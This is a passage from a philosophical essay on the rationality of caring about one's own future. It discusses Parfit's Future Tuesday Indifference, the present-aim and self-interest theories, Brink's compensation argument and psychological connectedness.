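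Many people also need to look after themselves in order to achieve aims that are about something else. Someone who wants to finish a long book, or to see her grandchildren grow up, needs to stay healthy and solvent for years. And people who care about their lives as a whole may do so in different ways. One person might want the largest possible total of happiness, while another might want above all that her worst years be bearable. On the desire theory, each has reason to plan accordingly, without having to show that her conception of a good life is correct.

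But on the instrumental version, the reason lasts only as long as the concern does. If Ana cares about her old age in the morning and stops caring by the afternoon, without learning anything new, she loses her reason to have the treatment.

### What a desire theorist can say to someone who does not care

A desire theorist could point out to the nurse that her pain at 75 will burden a sister she loves, ask her to imagine the pain again, more vividly, or warn her that she will regret her refusal. But she may be unmoved if she has no sister, has already imagined the pain many times, and will feel the regret at an age she does not care about.

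He could also change the theory so that the desires she will have at 75 give her a reason today, but this would abandon the claim that reasons come from present desires. The changed theory would be close to the desire-based version of the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do what will best fulfil her desires over her whole life.

Some philosophers hope that the problem never arises, because they assume that anyone who knew the facts and thought clearly would most want whatever was best for her in the long run. Parfit calls this assumption psychological egoism. One can make it true by defining what is best for a person as whatever she most wants when well informed, but then the nurse's 10 units of pain are part of what is best for her, which is hard to believe. Parfit thinks the assumption is false as a description of actual people. Some people knowingly put their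 duty before their interests, and many have different desires at different times of life, so what they most want now is not what would best fulfil their desires overall.

The desire theorist's remaining option is to accept that the nurse has no reason to have the treatment. He can still call her imprudent, wish that she were different, and think that her friends have reason to change her mind. But he has to say that she is not overlooking any reason of her own. Parfit later used this kind of case against all desire-based theories, in what he called the Agony Argument (*On What Matters*, 2011). He argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, but that on desire-based theories a person with no relevant desire has no such reason, so these theories are false.

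A Humean will reject the first premise, which comes close to assuming that his theory is false. The argument still has some force, because many people are more confident that the nurse has some reason to avoid 10 units of pain than they are of any general theory about where reasons come from. But it gives someone who lacks this confidence no explanation of why she has that reason.

### How an aim could be irrational

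Hume exempted desires from criticism because he thought reasoning is concerned only with truth and falsity, and a desire cannot be false. Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire might therefore be irrational if it provides no reason for acting.

He adds that a person's reason for doing something is seldom just that she wants to do it. His reason for reading a book might be that it is witty, or that it explains the causes of the First World War. The reason can still depend on a desire, since he would have no reason to read about the causes of the war if he did not want to know them. But if the reason lies in the features of what someone wants, we can ask whether those features make it worth wanting.

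A Humean could agree with all of this and still think that whatever a fully informed person wants is worth wanting for that person. Parfit therefore has to rely mainly on examples to argue against this view. In one, a person wants to suffer great pain at some future time, although she will not enjoy it, feel less guilty because of it or benefit from it in any other way. Most of us would think this desire irrational.

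He is permissive about many other strange desires. He thinks physical likes and dislikes cannot be irrational, so it is no mistake to love cold showers, or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk while not minding very similar squeaks. He borrows from Nagel the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and calls that desire "an excellent whim". He even defends couples who are said to leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy, arguing that they may want to prevent the ecstasy from decaying.

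Parfit thinks it is most plausible to call a preference irrational when it is between different pains or pleasures. Someone who must have one of two pains and chooses the worse one may have a good explanation, such as penance or wanting to toughen herself. Without one, her preference looks like a mistake. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, finds Parfit's claim that ultimate aims can be irrational persuasive, but thinks Parfit gives less help with general criteria for identifying them.

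### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about all of his future except Tuesdays. On Tuesdays, he minds pain as much as anyone would. But beforehand he is indifferent to any pain or pleasure that will come on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday pain will be much worse, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar.

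Parfit argues that this man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. Preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational, so his pattern of concern is irrational. A 2007 blog post on the case, *examples of irrational desires*, similarly objects that the man's preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike.

The instrumental version has the peculiar result that the man has most reason on Monday to book the agonising operation for the next day, and most reason on Tuesday to cancel it. The case has the same structure as Nagel's example of the painted hall, but much more is at stake.

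Sharon Street defended the opposite view in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The "ideally coherent eccentrics" of her subtitle are people whose values are bizarre but consistent. If a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values, a coherent eccentric has reason to do bizarre things and is not irrational when she does them.

According to Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's description. His earlier self plots to make him suffer on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Our sense that something has gone wrong may then be partly a moral reaction to how the earlier self treats the Tuesday self.

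Alternatively, he might be indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Street calls this agent Indy. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but does not suffer from it in the ordinary way. When we picture Indy in detail, it seems quite sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

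Chappell objects that Indy does not really care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His preferences could be tracking a difference in what the pain is like, and anyone might prefer to have an operation when it will not make them suffer. To remove this complication, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

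1. On Tuesday, it gives him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary after someone has brainwashed him into thinking that it is Wednesday, so that he does not detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, it gives him moderate suffering.

Indy fits Parfit's pattern only if he chooses Tuesday, and in that case he no longer seems sensible. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all.

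This is a good reply to the claim that the pattern looks reasonable once we imagine it properly. Indy looked reasonable because, as far as we could tell, he wanted to avoid suffering like everyone else. But Chappell concludes only that real Future Tuesday Indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. Street could accept that Indy would choose the Tuesday session and insist that this is rational for him, since nothing in his own values counts against it. Whether he is irrational then depends on whether reasons can come from anything besides a person's values, and the machine case cannot settle that. The case does make the Humean position harder to accept, because the Humean can no longer reassure us that the agent is not really suffering.

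### From Tuesdays to old age

Nobody is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but many people care less about the distant future. Parfit calls a pattern of concern irrational "in the clearest way" only when someone cares less about a pain because of a purely positional property, one concerning only where or when the pain occurs, and this property draws an arbitrary line.

Parfit compares ordinary near bias with the attitude of an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because the three weeks count for him as only one and a half. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it will come in 53 weeks rather than 52. In ordinary near bias, concern fades gradually, and Parfit says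 that this bias is "perhaps defensible".

Ana's indifference to everything after seventy fails this test. A pain on the day before her seventieth birthday matters to her fully, and the same pain a few days later does not matter to her at all. But she can easily avoid the objection by letting her concern fade gradually through her sixties, so that by 75 it is below a fifth of its full strength. Her concern then has no sharp cutoff, and she still refuses the treatment.

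Another imaginary case suggests that the line is not the only problem, so removing it may not be a real improvement. Suppose a man cares fully about pain on Fridays and Saturdays, less about pain on Thursdays and Sundays, still less about pain on Wednesdays and Mondays, and not at all about pain on Tuesdays. His concern fades gradually, but he is no more rational than Parfit's man. His mistake is to think that a pain's place in the week can affect how much it matters. Sidgwick and his critics disagree about whether a pain's distance from the present can affect how much it matters, and the Tuesday case does not settle this. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, notes that people commonly regard some ways of caring about time as rational and others as irrational, and that this distinction is surprisingly hard to justify. The fact that near bias is much more common than indifference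 to Tuesdays does not justify it.

Someone who has no concern at all for her future is a different case. Parfit describes a man who gives generously to people within a mile of his home and hardly cares about anyone further away. Parfit thinks this pattern is irrational, but that a complete lack of concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". Someone who cares about nobody else at least draws no arbitrary line between strangers, and someone who cared about none of her future would likewise draw none between future days.

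The version of Ana who wants only to get through today is still open to the charge of arbitrariness, because she cares about this evening but not tomorrow morning, and midnight is as arbitrary a boundary as a seventieth birthday. But if she cared only about the present moment, she would distinguish only between the present and everything else. A critic would then have to show either that this distinction is also arbitrary or that reason requires some concern for the future, and the Tuesday case doesn't establish either claim.

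### Is the critical version too accommodating?

A critical present-aim theorist can add the missing requirement. Parfit formulates a version on which rationality requires each person to care about her own interests, and to care equally about all parts of her life, though this need not be her dominant concern. Since the self-interest theory also requires equal concern for all parts of a life, Parfit concludes that temporal neutrality does not distinguish it from the present-aim theory in its best form.

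Other theorists could add quite different requirements. Suppose the nurse can again choose between having the treatment and sparing a stranger 10 units of pain, and that either choice would cause her 2 units of pain. Suppose also that she cares about the stranger but not about her own old age.

| What the critical theorist adds | What follows for the nurse |
|---|---|
| No concern is required, and hers are not irrational | She should help the stranger, since that is what she wants |
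| Everyone must care equally about all parts of her own life, though this need not be her main concern | She has a reason to have the treatment, but may have more reason to help the stranger |
| Everyone must care about morality and other people's needs | She would have a reason to help the stranger even if she did not care about him |
| Everyone must care about her own interests, and it is irrational to care as much about anything else | She should have the treatment |
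| Everyone must care about morality, and it is irrational to care as much about anything else | If refusing to help would be wrong, she should help, and if morality permits either act, her other aims help to decide |

The fourth row coincides with the self-interest theory. The third and fifth give morality an authority that does not depend on whether she cares about it. Pettit and Smith note in *Parfit's P* (1997) that the present-aim theory is a class of theories, and that Parfit leaves several candidates open even after settling on the critical version and rejecting some forms of it. This invites the objection that the critical version can incorporate any rival, so accepting it commits nobody to anything.

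The objection is partly right, because the bare critical version conflicts with the Humean claim that no desire can be irrational or rationally required. But the bare version is compatible with the self-interest theory, since one form of it coincides with that theory. Someone who says only that she accepts the critical version has therefore not yet disagreed with Sidgwick about what Ana should do.

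Parfit saw this, and said that a theory that left every controversial question open would not be worth discussing. His case against the self-interest theory rests on the further claim that a person's concern for her own interests is not supremely rational. He imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows the facts and wants most of all to save them. He also knows that his choice will be worse for him, because if he let them die he would not be haunted by remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. He thinks that the desire to save them is no less rational than self-concern, and that it is therefore rational to act on it.

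A self-interest theorist might answer that his theory is about acts, so he can call the sacrifice irrational without criticising the desire behind it. Parfit thinks this answer is weak, because it is hard to see why acting on a desire should be irrational if the desire is not irrational, is no less rational than self-concern, and is what a well-informed person most wants to fulfil. The self-interest theorist therefore has to defend the claim in the fourth row of the table. Heroism is not the only challenge to that claim, because Parfit thinks that an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece, or a scientist's desire to make a fundamental discovery, may also be no less rational than the desire for a life that goes as well as possible.

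Parfit concedes that he has not proved this, and Adams regards the argument as a simple appeal to intuition. Parfit also tries to undermine the opposing intuition. He argues that people have assumed for more than two thousand years that it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself, and that Christian writers had no reason to question this because they believed that wrongdoers go to hell and that morality and self-interest therefore coincide. Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, thought Parfit had made a very good case against the self-interest theory on behalf of "a slightly more respectable version" of the view that it is rational to do what one now wants.

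The intuition is strong when someone gives up her life to save several others, but much weaker when the nurse accepts 10 units of pain to avoid 2, with no benefit to anyone else. One can therefore agree with Parfit about heroes and artists and still think that reason requires some concern for one's own future. Sidgwick's principle, on the weaker reading that Hurka distinguished, requires only that much.

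But if reason requires the nurse to care about her old age whether or not she does, it is unclear why this counts as a present-aim theory. Anomaly, in a review of *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Volume 1* (2013), suggests that it doesn't. In later work, including *Rationality and reasons* (2001), Parfit contrasted desire-based theories with value-based theories, on which our reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Anomaly argues that the critical version was value-based all along, since its distinctive claim is that reason requires some desires and condemns others.

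That goes a little too far, because on the critical version a person's optional aims still affect what she has most reason to do. If one of two equally gifted sisters wants to write a symphony and the other wants to prove a theorem, their desires give them most reason to do different things. On Parfit's later view, as Anomaly reports it, desires provide no reasons, so Parfit would have to explain the difference in some other way, perhaps by what each sister would enjoy.

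Anomaly has a point about required aims, however. If the nurse has a reason to have the treatment even though none of her present aims favours it, something other than those aims must explain that reason. A critical theorist could say that her pain at 75 will be bad and is therefore worth preventing now. This is close to Nagel's view, and a Humean will ask the critical theorist to defend it.

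## Parfit's comparison of persons with times, and the reply from compensation

Nagel hoped that anyone who saw why her own future gives her reasons would see that other people do too. Sidgwick had already noticed that one can also use the comparison to question concern for one's own future. An egoist may ask a utilitarian why he should give up any of his own happiness for others. But Sidgwick wrote that someone may fairly ask the egoist a similar question: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" If Ana needs a reason to suffer 2 units of pain for the stranger, she seems to need one to suffer 2 units now to benefit herself in twenty years.

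Sidgwick did not press the question. He remarked that, according to common sense, people don't need to be given reasons for seeking their own interest. He thought only followers of Hume had to take the question seriously, because they regard the lasting self as a fiction and a person as a series of feelings, and must explain why one part of the series should care about another part more than about anyone else's series.

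In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) finds two arguments combined in this passage. One depends on Hume's view of the self (Parfit returned to it when he discussed how closely a person's earlier and later selves are connected). The other relies only on the claim that if an agent may single out himself, he may also single out the present. Parfit suggests that Sidgwick missed the force of this second argument because, as a hedonist, he would have taken the rival to prudence to be the hedonistic Egoism of the Present, which is absurd. The more dangerous question for an egoist is why he should aim at his own greatest happiness if that is not what he now most wants or values.

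### "I" and "now"

A reason is agent-relative if it holds only for a particular person, and time-relative if it holds for that person only at a particular time. In these terms, Parfit's argument runs as follows:

1. On the self-interest theory, reasons are agent-relative. The fact that the treatment would be best for Ana gives her a reason to have it but gives the stranger no reason to help her get it.
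2. On the same theory, reasons are not time-relative. Ana's pain in 2046 gives her as much reason to act today as it would give her the day before.
3. "I" refers to a person in the same way as "now" refers to a time, and anyone who is deciding what to do is asking "What shall I do now?"
4. So a theory of reasons should treat the two alike. If a reason can have force for only one person, it can have force for that person at only one time.
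5. The self-interest theory does not treat them alike, so we should reject it.

Parfit calls the self-interest theory "incompletely relative" because it makes reasons relative to persons but not to times. Neutralism makes them relative to neither, and the present-aim theory makes them relative to both.

The fourth step has a modest version, on which reasons *can* be fully relative, and a bold version, on which they *must* be. The modest version allows for the present-aim theory but does not refute its rival, because one could accept that some reasons lapse when a person's aims change but deny that reasons to avoid pain do. Parfit needs the bold version to reach the conclusion, and he offers a test for applying it, which adds "now" to a claim that contains "I" but not "now". If the two claims conflict, we should reject the original. If they do not, anyone who accepts the original should also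 accept the new one.

Adding "now" turns "Reason requires me to aim at my own greatest happiness" into "Reason requires me to aim now at my own greatest happiness now." Under the first principle Ana should have the treatment, and under the second she should not, so the first fails the test. By contrast, "It is not irrational for me to care more about what happens to me" becomes "It is not irrational for me to care more now about what is happening to me now", and a person can hold both. The test therefore allows the claim that reason permits special concern for oneself, but not the claim that reason requires it. Parfit thinks the self-interest theory looks plausible because its defenders start from the permission, which is hard to deny, and treat it as a requirement.

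Much of ordinary morality passes the test. A doctor has special obligations to her current patients, and those obligations end when a patient moves to another doctor. Parents' obligations to their children need not refer to the present, because a child cannot stop being their child.

Even so, the test depends heavily on how two words work. Parfit says that the analogy is formal and that particular times do not resemble particular people. "Here" works much like "now", but nobody concludes that Ana may care less about a pain tomorrow because she will feel it in another city. Parfit explains that we can leave "here" out because an agent cannot be in two places when she acts, so "What shall I do now?" is already a complete question. That is true, but the fact that a question needs a word does not show that what the word refers to has special weight in the answer.

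A better argument for giving the present a special status would appeal to what the present is like. In *Rationality and Time*, a paper from the same year, Parfit points out that it sounds absurd to call someone irrational for minding her agony more while she is in agony. Pain matters only because of what it is like when it is present, and a pain that stayed forever in the future would not matter. But he also gives the self-interest theorist a good answer, which is that Ana can mind a present pain more without letting this decide what she does, because her pain in 2046 will be present too when it comes, and she will mind it just as much.

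### Proximus

The same paper describes an imaginary man, Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. He might accept ten hours of pain next year to avoid one hour later today. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret his attitude. Parfit includes the lack of regret to make the comparison fair, since philosophers usually assume that self-interested people do not regret favouring themselves.

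A self-interest theorist might say that the first rule of rationality is to reject what one knows to be worse. Proximus accepts this rule when two pains differ only in how bad they are. But the pains he is choosing between also differ in timing, and he chooses the worse one only when its delay matters more to him now than how much worse it is.

The obvious reply is that the ten hours of pain will be just as bad when they come as they would be today. Parfit calls this an excellent argument and by far the best objection to Proximus's attitude, but he thinks a self-interest theorist cannot use it, because another person's pain is also just as bad as one's own. If Ana may choose 10 units of pain for the stranger over 2 for herself, something besides the amount of pain must be relevant. Proximus can then ask why she may consider who will feel a pain if he may not consider when someone will feel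 it.

Ana could answer that the stranger's pain is less painful *to her*, since she will not feel it at all, while Proximus will feel every minute of his. Parfit replies that this conflates two claims. The first is that a later pain is no less painful, which is equally true of the stranger's pain. The second is that a later pain is no less one's own. This is also true, but it only means that a difference in time is not a difference in person, which Proximus never denied. The self-interest theorist has to show that the difference between persons matters and the difference in time does not, and pointing out that the two are distinct is not enough to show this.

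Parfit claims only that this argument fails, and allows that others may show that personal identity has a significance that timing lacks. The self-interest theorist could also claim, without argument, that we simply see that "who?" matters and "when?" does not. Parfit doubts that we see this, mainly because most of us would rather have a pain in the past than in the future.

### Towards neutralism or towards the present

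A neutralist can still say that a later pain hurts no less, because she says the same about the stranger's pain. Someone convinced by the objection to Proximus may therefore become a neutralist rather than a present-aim theorist.

The same thing happens if the self-interest theorist borrows Nagel's claim that a reason's force extends over time, so that Ana already has the reason she will have in 2046. Parfit asks in response why its force should not also extend to other people. A neutralist will say that if the pain can give a reason to a woman who will not feel it for twenty years, it can also give one to somebody who will never feel it.

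The comparison between persons and times implies only that we should treat the two alike, so which theory we reach depends on what else we believe. Someone who is sure that she need not suffer for strangers will move towards the present-aim theory, while someone who is sure that she must provide for her old age will move towards neutralism, as Nagel did. Someone who is equally sure of both has some reason to doubt the comparison, though she will want to know where it goes wrong.

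Sidgwick described how an egoist can resist neutralism. If the egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that it is no more important to the universal good than anyone else's equal happiness. But if he says only that his happiness is the ultimate end *for him*, Sidgwick sees no way to argue him out of egoism. This defence leaves the egoist badly placed against a present-aim theorist, who can make the equally modest claim that what she now aims at is the ultimate end *for her now*.

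### Why persons might be special

Near the end of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick himself holds that nobody can reject the "real and fundamental" distinction between one person and another without going against common sense. He thinks each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. He does not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not be fundamental in deciding what a person ultimately ought to aim at.

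This puts the burden of proof on the neutralist, but it does not yet answer Proximus, who can agree that persons are really distinct and add that times are too. Answering him also requires the claim that the distinction between times within a life is not fundamental in the same way.

In *Why Should I Be Moral?*, an Oxford thesis that Parfit supervised, Hooker (1986) claims on behalf of the self-interest theorist that it is no criticism of a theory that it treats persons and times differently, if it is "neutral where it should be neutral and relative where it should be relative". Ana today is the same person as Ana in 2046 but not the same person as the stranger, so her relation to her later self is utterly different from her relation to him.

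Parfit answers that two relations can be radically different and still be alike in the relevant respects. He uses belief as an example. If James now believes that it will rain on 1 June, it would be irrational for him also to believe now that it will not. But Henry can rationally believe that it will not, and so can James next week, if he has changed his mind. The rationality of a belief therefore depends on who has it and when. Parfit suggests that the rationality of desires and actions may be relative in the same two ways.

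Hooker makes two objections. The first is that reasons for action may not work like reasons for belief. Some philosophers think, for example, that it is irrational to accept empirical beliefs one knows to be incompatible, but not irrational to accept incompatible claims about what one ought to do. Hooker admits that this objection is not compelling unless he can identify a relevant difference between the two kinds of reasons, and that he has not done so.

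His second objection grants the analogy and relies on the distinction between objective and subjective rationality. The examples of James and Henry concern consistency with what each already believes, which is a matter of subjective rationality. The dispute about prudence, as Parfit himself says, concerns what people really have most reason to do. The natural objective standard for beliefs is truth, which does not vary between persons or times. If it will rain on 1 June, James and Henry would both be right to believe so, this week and next. So at the objective level, the analogy counts against the present-aim theory. But it also gives little support to the self-interest theory, which treats reasons as relative to persons. If reasons for action were like truth in this respect, neutralism would be true.

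Temkin (2019), in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, questions the general assumption that we should treat persons, times and places alike. He considers only how good an outcome is, leaving aside anyone's special duties or prerogatives. He first compares times with places. Suppose civilisations will exist here and in three distant galaxies for the next thousand years, and everything beyond the fourth galaxy is empty. Temkin hardly minds the emptiness. But if the four civilisations come one after another and the universe is then lifeless for ever, he minds a great deal, even though the later civilisations would have nothing to do with ours.

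His argument about persons and times relies less on this sort of reaction. He compares two endless histories with the same people, each of whom lives for a hundred years. In the first history, everyone has a good life after at most one bad day. In the second, everyone has a bad life after at most one good day. So many people are born each day that the newcomers always outnumber everybody else by at least two to one. On the third day of the first history, 18 people are badly off and 9 are well off, and in the second history the numbers are reversed. The second history is therefore better on every day, even though the first is better for everyone who lives in it. Temkin thinks the first is clearly better, so in this case persons matter more than times.

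That is good evidence against any general rule that persons and times deserve the same treatment, but it does not give the self-interest theorist the particular difference she needs. In another case, Temkin ranks times above persons. He would rather have 500 billion people flourish in each of two long periods than have all of them live in the first period, slightly better off, and leave the second empty. Thinking it important in itself that good lives fill different periods does not obviously support Sidgwick's view. Also, Parfit's argument was about "I" and "now", whereas Temkin's histories do not involve anyone's point of view.

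### Getting something back

*Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* offers a more specific account of what is special about persons, which Brink takes from a complaint about utilitarianism. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend to a whole society the kind of choice that is reasonable for one person, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick explained the complaint in terms of compensation. People often accept a pain for a greater benefit to themselves. But if one person bears a burden so that another can have a greater benefit, the first "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

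Brink uses this idea to defend prudence. If Ana has the treatment, she gives up 2 units and also escapes the 10, so her compensation is automatic. If she helps the stranger, she gives up 2 units and gets nothing in return, unless he returns the favour. This would explain why it matters who benefits from a sacrifice but not when, since Ana still receives a benefit that comes to her later.

This explanation is attractive, but it uses the principle for a new purpose. Nozick was concerned with what we may impose on people, and concluded that nobody is entitled to force an uncompensated sacrifice on anyone. A neutralist could agree and still think that Ana has as much reason to spare the stranger as to spare herself. Nor does compensation by itself make a sacrifice compulsory. Since Ana would get 10 units back for 2, she could not complain that prudence requires her to lose out. But she might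 still turn the offer down, as someone might turn down a profitable investment because he has no interest in being rich, and we would need a further argument to show that she was irrational.

The account also addresses only half of Proximus's question. It gives a reason for caring about who benefits, but he can accept that he will be compensated and still say that the compensation is worth less to him now because it comes late. If we reply that 10 units in twenty years fully make up for 2 units today, we are counting the later units at full value, which is what he disputes.

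### Does the present self get anything back?

Brink considers a more radical objection. If we think of Ana's life as having parts, the part that suffers today is not the part that enjoys the relief in 2046. Today's Ana seems to get no more in return from the later Ana than from the stranger. Parfit (1986) thought that his view of personal identity supports this conclusion, and that compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between people.

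Brink replies that the objection needs a subject smaller than a person, and that a suitable one is hard to find. Suppose we divide a life as finely as possible, into momentary selves. A momentary self does not last long enough to do anything or to benefit from anything done earlier, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is compensated. Many of the best things in life, such as finishing a worthwhile project, are possible only for a being that lasts over time.

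If we choose longer segments instead, we have to say how long. Today belongs to Ana's present week, to the next ten years of her life, to the next thirty, and to countless other overlapping stretches. The ten-year segment bears the 2 units and gets nothing back, but the thirty-year segment gets the full 10. Whether today's sacrifice is compensated therefore depends on the length we choose, and no fact about today determines which length is right.

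Brink thinks the whole person is the natural unit to choose, though we can also pick out segments of a life. The segments have to share one body and cooperate in long projects, and they overlap like the strands of a rope. Many of our ideals are also about what sort of person to be or what sort of life to lead, and only a whole life can satisfy them.

One might object that a whole person cannot make a decision, since much of her lies in the future and she is, as Brink puts it, "not all there" at the time. Brink replies that a nation can pass laws or start a war although most of its citizens take no direct part, because some people represent the rest. Similarly, Ana's present self can act on behalf of the whole of Ana. Brink adds in a note that one might prefer to deny that persons have temporal parts. That would be a problem for the objection, which depends on such parts, but not for prudence.

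The analogy shows how a whole can act through one of its parts, but not that the part must act in the interest of the whole. We can criticise a government that neglects some of its citizens because governing is an office with duties, and a critic of prudence will ask what gives Ana's present self a similar office. Brink's best answer is probably that the question is misconceived, because Ana is the person whose life it is, not a temporary official who could have had other loyalties.

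That reply is persuasive against someone who thinks that today's self is the real agent and has interests of its own. Brink calls this opponent a presentist, someone who thinks that an agent has reason to do only what promotes his own present interest. But a present-aim theorist need not think either of these things. Parfit suspected that it makes no sense to speak of the interests of "me-now". On the present-aim theory, the agent is Ana, the whole person, and only the force of her reasons depends on the time. Brink's replies make it hard to deny that the treatment is good for her, but the theory does not require her to deny it. She can also agree that she herself will get the relief and that no smaller self has a grievance. If she does not now care about that relief, she will still say that it gives her no reason to act now.

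### Sharing out the good within a life

Brink points out that even if the objection about parts succeeded, it might not justify favouring the present. Those who complain that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons usually conclude that we should show concern for each person, and perhaps aim at equality or give priority to the worst off. By the same reasoning, we should show concern for each part of a life, which rules out ordinary bias towards the present.

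This helps against a critic who follows Rawls, but not against one who follows the egoist, since egoists accept that persons are separate without concluding that they owe concern to each of them. But it does bring out the traditional theory of prudence's assumption that equal concern for every part of a life requires making the total as large as possible, when the two are distinct. Brink cites 1989 work by Dennis McKerlie that explores two alternatives, equality between the parts of a life and maximin, which means making the worst part as good as possible.

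The three views agree about Ana's original case. Now suppose she also has an illness that will cause her 12 units of pain today whatever she does.

| Ana's situation and choice | Pain today | Pain in twenty years | Total | Pain at the worse time | Gap between the two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise well, has the treatment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Otherwise well, refuses | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
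| Already ill, has the treatment | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Already ill, refuses | 12 | 10 | 22 | 12 | 2 |

In both cases, the treatment gives her the smaller total. If she is otherwise well, it also gives her the less painful worst time and the smaller gap. If she is already ill, refusing it is better on both of those measures. By refusing, she would spread her suffering more evenly, or spare herself at the time when she is worst off, but she would suffer 8 more units overall.

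Her reason for refusing would have nothing to do with today being the present. If the 12 units were due in 2046 instead, both alternatives would favour the treatment even more strongly. Proximus, by contrast, favours the near future whether or not he is badly off in it.

Brink's account of compensation supports maximising the total. A bad day can be worth having for the sake of a better year if the same person has both, whereas one person's bad life is no better for him because someone else has a good one. Alternatives such as maximin, which makes the worst part of a life as good as possible, also bring back the problem of segments, because we have to decide which parts to compare. A week of terrible pain may fall in the best decade of someone's life, so maximin has different implications depending on whether we compare weeks or decades.

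Someone could accept these consequences and still claim to follow Sidgwick in regarding the future neither less nor more than the present. But when she is already ill, she prefers avoiding 2 units of pain today to avoiding 10 units later, so she would have to reject the practical version of his principle, which tells her not to prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one. Sidgwick treated the practical version as the form in which his principle appears to most people, but that is right only if equal concern aims at the largest total.

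## Caring less about a future self who is less closely connected

The reply from compensation assumes that the woman who escapes the pain in 2046 will be Ana just as fully as the woman who has the treatment today. Parfit agreed that she will be Ana, but thought this matters less than it seems to. In *Reasons and Persons* he argued that a person's identity over time consists in psychological relations, that one of these relations usually weakens over the years, and that as it does, a person may reasonably care less. This argument does not depend on his comparison of "I" with "now", so someone who rejects the comparison still has to answer it.

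### Connectedness and continuity

The idea that identity is psychological goes back to John Locke, who explained identity in terms of memory. Parfit added other links. He defined psychological connectedness as "the holding of particular direct psychological connections" (quoted in Bartels and Rips, 2010, *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*). A person is connected to her earlier self when she remembers something she did then, carries out a plan she made then, or still has a belief, desire or trait she had then. There can be more or fewer of these links, so connectedness comes in degrees. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if there are enough links between them. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections.

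Let A, B and C be the same woman at 20, 45 and 70, and suppose we could list the hundred memories, plans, beliefs and traits that matter most to her at each age. At 45 she still has 50 of the hundred she had at 20. At 70 she still has 50 of the hundred she had at 45, and all but five of those date from after she was 20. If half is enough for strong connectedness, A is strongly connected to B, and B to C, so A is continuous with C, even though only five items connect A to C directly. On Parfit's view A and C are still the same person, because the chain between them is unbroken and does not branch.

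### From weaker links to weaker concern

The case that leads Parfit to mention branches also leads him to think that identity is not what matters. In this case, surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and two people wake up, both with her memories and character. As *The Time Relative Account of Interests* explains, the two are different people, and Parfit concludes that the original woman has ceased to exist. Yet most of what mattered to her in continuing to exist has survived in both of them. So the relations that normally make up identity, rather than identity itself, make it rational for her to care about the future.

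His argument about prudence then runs as follows:

1. Connectedness is one of the two relations that give a person reason to be specially concerned about her own future. Continuity is the other.
2. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over long periods.
3. If one of the grounds for caring about something will hold to a lesser degree, it can be rational to care less about it.
4. So a person can rationally care less about her further future.

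This discount rate applies to weaker psychological connections rather than to distance in time. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) described ordinary near bias as a discount rate with respect to time, which the philosopher C. I. Lewis had called "fractional prudence". Suppose Ana will suffer a pain in 2046, twenty years from now, and compare two ways her life might go before then. In one, she keeps much the same work, friends and convictions. In the other, she undergoes a religious conversion in 2030, drops most of her plans and loses touch with almost everyone she now knows. Near bias gives the pain the same weight in both cases because it is equally far away, whereas Parfit's argument allows her to care less about it in the second. His argument does not justify putting off a pain until tomorrow, since she is about as closely connected to herself tomorrow as anyone can be.

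How much discounting this allows depends on how fast connectedness declines. Ana should have the treatment as long as she gives her later pain more than a fifth of its full weight. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases*, a book that rejects all such discounting, suggests that the reviewer's self in ten years is perhaps 75 per cent "me". If that figure compounds, Ana's pain in twenty years keeps about 56 per cent of its weight, and she could refuse the treatment only if the pain were at least about 56 years away. So a mild discount for connectedness conflicts with Sidgwick's equal concern but gives the same verdict as his view on most ordinary imprudence.

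### Brink's objections

*Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* argues that Parfit's conclusion is too modest for his own premises. If concern ought to follow the relations that matter, then caring less when they are weaker should be required, not just permitted. Brink then tries to show that it is neither required nor permitted, starting with self-reform. An addict who gives up his addiction, or a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance, changes a great deal psychologically. If that change reduces connectedness, the reformed person's good should count for less now, so he has less prudential reason to reform.

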